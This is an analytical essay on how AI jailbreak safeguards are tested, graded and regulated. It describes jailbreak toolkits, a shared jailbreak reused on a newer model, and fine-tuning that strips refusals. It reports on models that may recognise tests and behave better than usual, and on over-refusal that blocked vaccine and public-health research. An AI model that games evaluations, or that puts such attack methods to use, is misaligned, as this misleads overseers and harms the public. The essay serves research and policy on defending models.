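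A newer review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers a wider range of company conduct. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the index, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

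In risk assessment, the area closest to red-teaming, the Future of Life Institute gave its three leading companies a C+ each, and four of the nine companies failed. But FAR.AI's tests that month found Google's model far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so equal grades for assessing risks don't mean equally strong safeguards. eWeek also warns against treating the scores as certificates of how safely individual models perform.

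The grades have other weaknesses. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D. One of the seven experts, David Krueger, is an outspoken critic of the industry who calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The experts also considered matters such as military contracts, which have little to do with jailbreaks. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5.

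The specific findings are more useful than the grades because other people can check them. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions. They couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. The index also found that all three leading companies and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a bad test result has no fixed consequence, a company that wants to release its model can more easily explain the result away.

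A system card can be accurate even though the company graded its own model, but selective reporting is harder to detect than a false number. If a company ran 20 tests and published only the 15 that went well, the card could give a quite wrong overall impression even if every figure in it were correct. A company could guard against this suspicion by publishing its list of tests before running them.

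### When rivals tested each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models as an alternative to self-grading and published the results at the same time. The simulated scenarios covered misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). No model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

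VentureBeat, however, lists o4-mini, o3 and Claude 4 among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks, and names GPT-4.1 as a general chat model that was susceptible to misuse. Both accounts of o4-mini may be right, because a model can resist tricks and still comply with a direct request for something harmful. A good score against jailbreaks therefore doesn't by itself show that a model refuses what it should.

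A test by a competitor is more credible than a self-assessment because a competitor has little reason to hide a model's flaws. It might have reason to exaggerate them, but in this exchange both companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which may have encouraged fairness or leniency. The exchange is also unlikely to replace independent testing. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Anthropic expected closely coordinated efforts like this to be a small part of its safety evaluations.

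### Access and legal protection for outsiders

Outside researchers have fewer conflicts of interest, but companies' terms of service often forbid the prompts they need to send, and a company could close their accounts or sue them. Unless researchers are protected, these rules mainly deter honest people, since criminals ignore them. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for two promises in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to suspend their accounts.

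After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its legal protection for researchers to cover some research on model safety. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. This defeats much of the purpose of legal protection, because researchers need it most when the company dislikes their findings.

The promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep safely. The Chinese group that used Claude Code for espionage claimed to be testing its targets' defences, and a safe harbour open to anybody who made such a claim would have protected its accounts. Longpre and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that independent third parties could help review applications in advance or disputed suspensions afterwards. Reviewing suspensions afterwards seems safer, because an attacker would gain nothing from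 it, though an honest researcher would lose some time.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a standard report for flaws that researchers find. It would include the system affected, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it breaks and an estimate of how often it occurs. The frequency matters because a harmful answer that appears once in a thousand tries may need a different response from one that appears every time. A coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. In 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for an independent body to do much the same job.

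On January 20, HackerOne (2026) published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that companies can adopt. Participating companies promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. But HackerOne's standard wording covers only a company's own systems and doesn't bind third parties. Someone who tests a shop's chatbot may therefore have permission from the shop but not from the company whose model the chatbot uses.

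CyberScoop adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI, for instance, selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to hire for each test.

American law only partly protects researchers who test AI models. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute, but HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The Copyright Office declined to exempt AI researchers from a law against bypassing digital locks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office reasoned partly that the law doesn't apply to some common testing techniques, which would help researchers who use only those techniques.

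Despite the lack of protection, outsiders have published a great deal of critical research, including FAR.AI's leaderboard and the Italian study of Claude. But the lack of protection probably affects who does the work and what they study. Researchers with a contract or a university's lawyers can take more risks than those without. Nobody can suspend access to an open-weight model running on a researcher's own computer, which may be one reason so many laboratory papers use small open-weight models, though these are also cheaper and let researchers examine their internal workings.

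### Models that notice a test

Even an independent tester may get misleading results if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Newer, more capable models may well be better at this.

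A model that recognises a test may not behave differently as a result, but if it does, the test could greatly understate how often the model fails. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests it takes for tests and 90% of the others. If it recognises 80% of the requests in a test, it will fail to refuse 2.8% of them. Assuming it never mistakes real attackers for testers, it will fail to refuse 10% of their requests.

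This problem is more serious for tests of a model's own conduct, such as whether it would sabotage its users, than for tests of misuse. A model that refuses because a request looks like a jailbreak test should also refuse an attacker who sends the same text. But standard test questions are unusually blunt, so refusing them is weak evidence that a model would refuse a request with a believable cover story. GAO's undercover tests avoided most of this problem because the investigators improvised as ordinary users would.

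### Have lasting jailbreaks discredited the field?

Researchers have published jailbreaks since the first popular chatbots, and testers still find new ones. Using developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that prompt-injection attacks still succeeded about half the time within ten tries. This gives some support to the view that safety training has failed. If the tries were independent, the success rate would be about 6.7% per try.

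But the same figures had been falling, and prompt injection isn't the same problem as a user's jailbreak. Whether the safeguards failed also depends on what they were supposed to do. No developer has shown that it has a model nobody can jailbreak, but some have made real progress if the aim was to make misuse slower and more expensive. Fixed disguises now rarely work on the best-defended models, which also take expert testers longer to break.

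Progress is very uneven across models, so a single verdict on the field hides the most important differences. FAR.AI could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro cheaply in 2026. The criticism that safety work has failed is much fairer for such models than for the best-defended ones. Even for those, Bengio and colleagues stress that there is little evidence about how well safeguards work in the real world.

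### Is the information public anyway?

The opposite criticism is that jailbreak research exaggerates the danger, because a model that explains how to make a bomb is only repeating what anyone can read elsewhere. Feffer and colleagues partly agree, noting that researchers use the bomb question by default even though related information is available on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. But developers say their models should refuse the question, so an answer shows that the safeguard is brittle, whether or not researchers find the answer itself alarming.

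This is a sound defence of such experiments, as long as researchers claim no more than that. A harmless but forbidden question can test a safeguard, and *The Jailbreak Tax* used school maths in this way. A paper goes wrong when it measures how easily a refusal breaks and then describes the result as a measure of danger to the public.

Feffer and colleagues also think researchers have put too much effort into risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech. They reviewed 104 papers, of which 69 dealt only with such risks and 19 only with risks they consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data or material for phishing. Their distinction is questionable, because they class bomb-making instructions as disputed and phishing emails as unacceptable in any context, even though companies write fake phishing emails to train their staff.

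Public information can also become more useful once a model has found it, put it together and corrected the user's mistakes. GAO thought the chatbots had done this in its tests, though it had no comparison group to prove it. Some output isn't public at all, such as the working exploits Claude Mythos 5 can write, which a search engine can't supply if nobody has written them yet. Critics had a much stronger case that the alarm over Fable 5 was exaggerated, because weaker models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken model.

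The two criticisms also weaken each other, because failing to block a jailbroken answer is a minor failure if the answer contains nothing useful. Critics on either side therefore need to say which requests they mean and compare the answers with what the same person could have found without the model.

### What a published evaluation should state

Feffer and colleagues ask for a minimum of four things in a red-team report: the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the system went through. The problems with attack success rates and static tests described earlier call for several more. Before relying on a published evaluation, a reader should be able to find:

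- **The system:** the exact version, the date, and which safeguards were on.
- **The testers:** who they were, who paid them, what access they had, and whether the developer could veto publication.
- **The attacker they imitated:** the skill, time, money and number of tries allowed, and whether the attacks adapted to the defence.
- **The requests:** how the testers chose them, and how often the system refused harmless ones on similar subjects.
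- **The criterion for success:** what counted as a harmful answer, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong.
- **The counts:** all attempts and successes, including tests that went badly, with a margin of error.
- **The comparison:** how the same model did without safeguards and, for any claim about real danger, how people did without the model.
- **The follow-up:** what the developer changed, whether anyone tested it again, and which risks nobody tested.

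## Why known weaknesses stay open

Developers often leave well-known weaknesses open even after testers report them. The problem is partly technical, since trained refusals tend to fail in situations that training didn't cover. But stricter filters also annoy honest customers, some companies don't use defences that their competitors already run, and laws rarely specify how strong a safeguard has to be.

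### The cost of a stricter filter

Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking requests catches more disguised attacks, but it also blocks more innocent questions that look suspicious. Attackers are rare, so the classifier soon blocks more innocent people than attackers.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 9,999 of them. Even if it also catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, fewer than one in 100 of the requests it blocks is harmful. The same classifier might do as follows at three thresholds (the numbers are made up):

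| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 10,000 |

Going from a lenient threshold to a medium one blocks 30 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught, and going from medium to strict blocks 600 more. Blocking 600 harmless requests may be worthwhile to stop one for a nerve agent, but not to stop one for a rude limerick, so it makes sense to set different thresholds for different subjects.

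A classifier with a low overall false-alarm rate can still block a large share of the harmless requests on one topic. If it wrongly blocks 1% of a million requests, and all 10,000 of those false alarms fall on the 20,000 requests about biology, it blocks about half of all biology questions.

According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers from the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web gives the episode one sentence and doesn't say which version of Claude they used or how long the problem lasted. The case is evidence that false alarms can interfere with public health work during an outbreak, but it doesn't show how much damage this one did.

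Other anecdotes fit the same pattern. A user in the forum thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* reported that Claude would discuss the virus but flagged the chat when asked about developing a vaccine. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist answering the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines says ChatGPT and Claude restricted the work, while DeepSeek helped. If this is common, strict filters push honest researchers towards the least guarded models, which attackers also use.

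Vaccine research is hard to separate from weapons research because the two share methods. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Even experts can disagree about what counts as harmful. Timm and colleagues had two specialists rate each of 180 technical requests that were supposed to have no innocent use, and the specialists partly disagreed about which chemistry and explosives requests were harmful and technically sound.

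When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were almost certainly harmless, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). On August 7 it introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Students and patients should notice the difference most. Fable 5 still won't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their research.

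The 85% drop suggests that The Next Web is too pessimistic in calling the conflict between safety and usefulness "structural, not solvable". A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold for blocking, which lets more attacks through, or by making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which doesn't have to. Anthropic apparently did some of both. It rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, and its diagram shows a smaller safety margin between clearly harmless requests and dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figures comparing its resistance to jailbreaks with that of the old one.

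A false alarm also does less harm if the user still gets an answer. Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing them. This works well for a student who wants to understand a lab result, but it doesn't help a scientist who needs abilities that only the stronger model has.

### Defences that some companies don't use

Over-refusal can't explain the worst failures. *Security Stress Test*, published by FAR.AI in May 2026, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

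One of the three was a jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, that somebody had shared on social media. It worked every time on the new model without any changes and took about 15 minutes of an attacker's effort. The other two took an estimated 45 minutes and two and a half hours.

The DeepSeek-V4-Pro results are evidence of neglect more than of a problem with open weights. FAR.AI stresses that nobody can patch the copies of this open-weight model that people have downloaded, but the researchers attacked it through DeepSeek's own online service. DeepSeek could have put a classifier in front of the model on that service, which it controlled, or at least blocked a piece of text that had been public since the previous version.

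Two months later, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks on a set list can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. The list contains the 67 building blocks behind FAR.AI's leaderboard and rules for combining them, but excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

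Timm and colleagues describe the standard as a minimum. They say that if a model fails it, somebody could jailbreak the model in a way that better engineering would have prevented, but that passing does not make a model secure. They infer that the necessary defences exist because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination they tried. They recommend classifiers that check requests and answers independently, and monitors that read a model's reasoning and internal signals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

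Buyers can't easily compare the claims AI companies make about their own products. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, how they compare, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

However, the proposal covers only resistance to attack, so a model that refused everything would pass. Any version that governments adopt should also limit over-refusal. A fixed list also gives developers a reason to train against it, which is how so many published defences came to look better than they were. FAR.AI plans to update the list, and the huge number of possible combinations makes it harder to memorise, but a high score would still be weak evidence that a model can resist a new kind of attack.

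FAR.AI also goes too far when it calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is fair for an old jailbreak that still works word for word, but not for the universal jailbreaks that experts keep finding in the best-defended models. FAR.AI itself says that the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, so a smaller company can't copy them quickly.

### Models that nobody can recall

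Developers of open-weight models cannot enforce some defences, however much they spend, because anyone who runs a copy on their own hardware can leave out the classifiers and keep using that copy after a safer version is released.

Further training can also remove a model's trained refusals, even in closed models if the company lets customers fine-tune them. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI researchers report that fine-tuning made models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek, comply with harmful requests. A company can inspect the training data customers upload or withdraw its fine-tuning service, but neither safeguard is possible when people fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computers.

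The remaining option is to make the model less capable of harm in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which text about biological threats had been filtered out. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right papers could get help interpreting them. A model with a search tool might find the papers itself.

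Some developers of biological AI models leave data about viruses out of training. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that these developers have no expert guidance on which data is dangerous, so they have to make their best guess. Axios adds that other people can fine-tune a model on the missing data if that data is still on the web. Pannu would let legitimate researchers have the data but stop anonymous downloads.

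Controlling access to data makes sense for new and unusually dangerous datasets, but it can't do much about material that thousands of people have already copied. Filtering training data can also block legitimate use, as over-refusal does. A model that never learned virology can't help virologists with their work, and vetting them doesn't restore the missing knowledge. A developer that offers a closed model, by contrast, can give vetted scientists a less restricted version.

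### Why one fix leaves the relatives

An ordinary software flaw is often in a particular piece of code that programmers can see. Correcting that code stops every attack that depended on it, and programmers can test the correction directly. Software fixes can still go wrong. The first patch for Log4Shell, for example, was incomplete, and users had to install further updates.

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, so a developer can't fix a weakness by correcting one line of code. Instead, the developer usually trains the model or its classifier on examples of the attack. A reworded attack gets through if this training generalises too little, but training that generalises too much makes the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack. This happened in a milder form with the classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's bypass of Fable 5.

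Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so for their toolkit they wrote a new version of each one based on the same idea. The toolkit's 67 building blocks consist of 23 basic strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 optional additions, 17 ways of transforming the text or turning it into an image, and 6 follow-up messages. Each attack uses exactly one basic strategy.

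There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so blocking one exact prompt achieves almost nothing. Making the model immune to one of the 23 basic strategies would still leave about 96% of the combinations, assuming each strategy accounts for an equal share. Blocking one of the optional additions would leave about half, since each addition is either present or absent.

Most of those combinations don't work, so counting them exaggerates the developer's task. The experienced red-teamer succeeded mainly with a small set of techniques, some of which worked across several models and subjects. A developer should start with the techniques that make the most attacks succeed, then test its fixes against new combinations of them. A classifier is also easier to retrain than the main model. Anthropic trained and released its new classifier for Fable 5 less than three weeks after the government's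 order.

xAI's repairs seem to have been much narrower. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology, so either xAI repaired nothing else or its repair didn't carry over to other subjects.

Even good repairs won't prevent every new jailbreak. When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic said it suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider" (quoted in NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*). The UK AI Security Institute's test results support this.

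### Who bears the cost

A company pays for its safeguards, but strangers would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack. Customers complain when a safeguard blocks a harmless question, and they may leave for a competitor, but the company gets no similar feedback when a safeguard prevents an attack. For instance, developers and researchers complained of a surge in false alarms after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

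OpenAI has faced similar pressure. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Employees meanwhile kept finding problematic answers from GPT-5, some of which they thought a high-school biology student could follow. The executives' reason was legitimate, as the hantavirus case shows, but fewer refusals also suited the company commercially. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

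The cost of running safeguards is becoming a weaker excuse for leaving known weaknesses open. Anthropic's first classifiers needed 23.7% more computation, and their successor needs about 1% more. Thorough testing is still fairly expensive. Running all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks on all 360 requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team dropped unpromising attacks early and sent several hundred thousand prompts instead. That is a serious expense for a non-profit but a small one for a company that trains leading models. Hiring many skilled human testers is harder than paying for more prompts.

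Competition further weakens the incentive to fix known weaknesses. If an attacker can switch to a competitor's model, a company that spends heavily on safeguards may lose customers without making the public much safer. A rule that applied to every company would help, because none would lose customers to a rival by following it.

Companies sometimes accept a commercial cost without such a rule. Anthropic writes that it chose a broad biology filter for Fable 5, knowing it would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. But the filter also had a commercial benefit, since it let the company start selling the model sooner. And because the choice was voluntary, competitors remained free to set weaker filters.

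### What the rules require

Most companies' commitments to test and protect their models began as voluntary ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and that four more joined later. Each company writes its own policy, and signing the Seoul agreement created no legal duty.

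The United States combines voluntary arrangements with sudden intervention. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet that same month the government used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. An analysis published by Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice, but developers have no public standard for how strong their safeguards must be.

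California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. A user merely asking for dangerous help doesn't count as such an incident. When hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, OpenAI suspended their accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and The Decoder notes that the law did not require it to. Mandatory reporting would have drawbacks, since many of those people may have been curious, anxious or writing a novel.

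The EU has the most demanding law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to carry out adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. But it sets no minimum for jailbreak resistance, so a developer can test a model, find weaknesses and still argue that its precautions are adequate. Britain relies more on cooperation, with the UK AI Security Institute testing models by agreement with developers. This gives the institute unusually good access, but that access depends on the developers' goodwill.

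A legal minimum like FAR.AI's would address the most obvious neglect, such as failing to fix an old public jailbreak. It would do much less about open-weight models from developers outside a government's jurisdiction, because people can download the models from anywhere.

### Buying time

The UK AI Security Institute has argued that even temporary safeguards can give others time to prepare before a dangerous ability appears in a model that anyone can run.

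CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that its overall abilities were about eight months behind those of the best models, at the long end of the range the UK institute had cited. The estimate combines results from many tests, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

If a leading model can find a new kind of software flaw and vetted defenders get to use it first, an eight-month head start lets them repair a lot of important software before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works on this principle. Safeguards that some attackers get past can still be valuable during those months, because the attackers they delay have less unrepaired software left to attack.

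The same eight months helps much less against a new pathogen, because developing a vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment or getting every DNA-synthesis company to check its orders can take years. Safeguards on closed models would then delay the danger, but not long enough for anyone to remove it, unless the developers of open-weight models also kept the dangerous ability out of their models.

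A single universal jailbreak can also shorten the delay. If someone publishes one two months after a model's release, other attackers may not have to wait for the open-weight model. The developer can recover some of the remaining six months by blocking the jailbreak quickly. This is one reason the speed of repair may matter as much as how long the safeguard held at first.

The argument also assumes that people use the time a safeguard gives them. If companies don't fix their software and governments don't prepare, a safeguard that holds for eight months only postpones the same harm by eight months.
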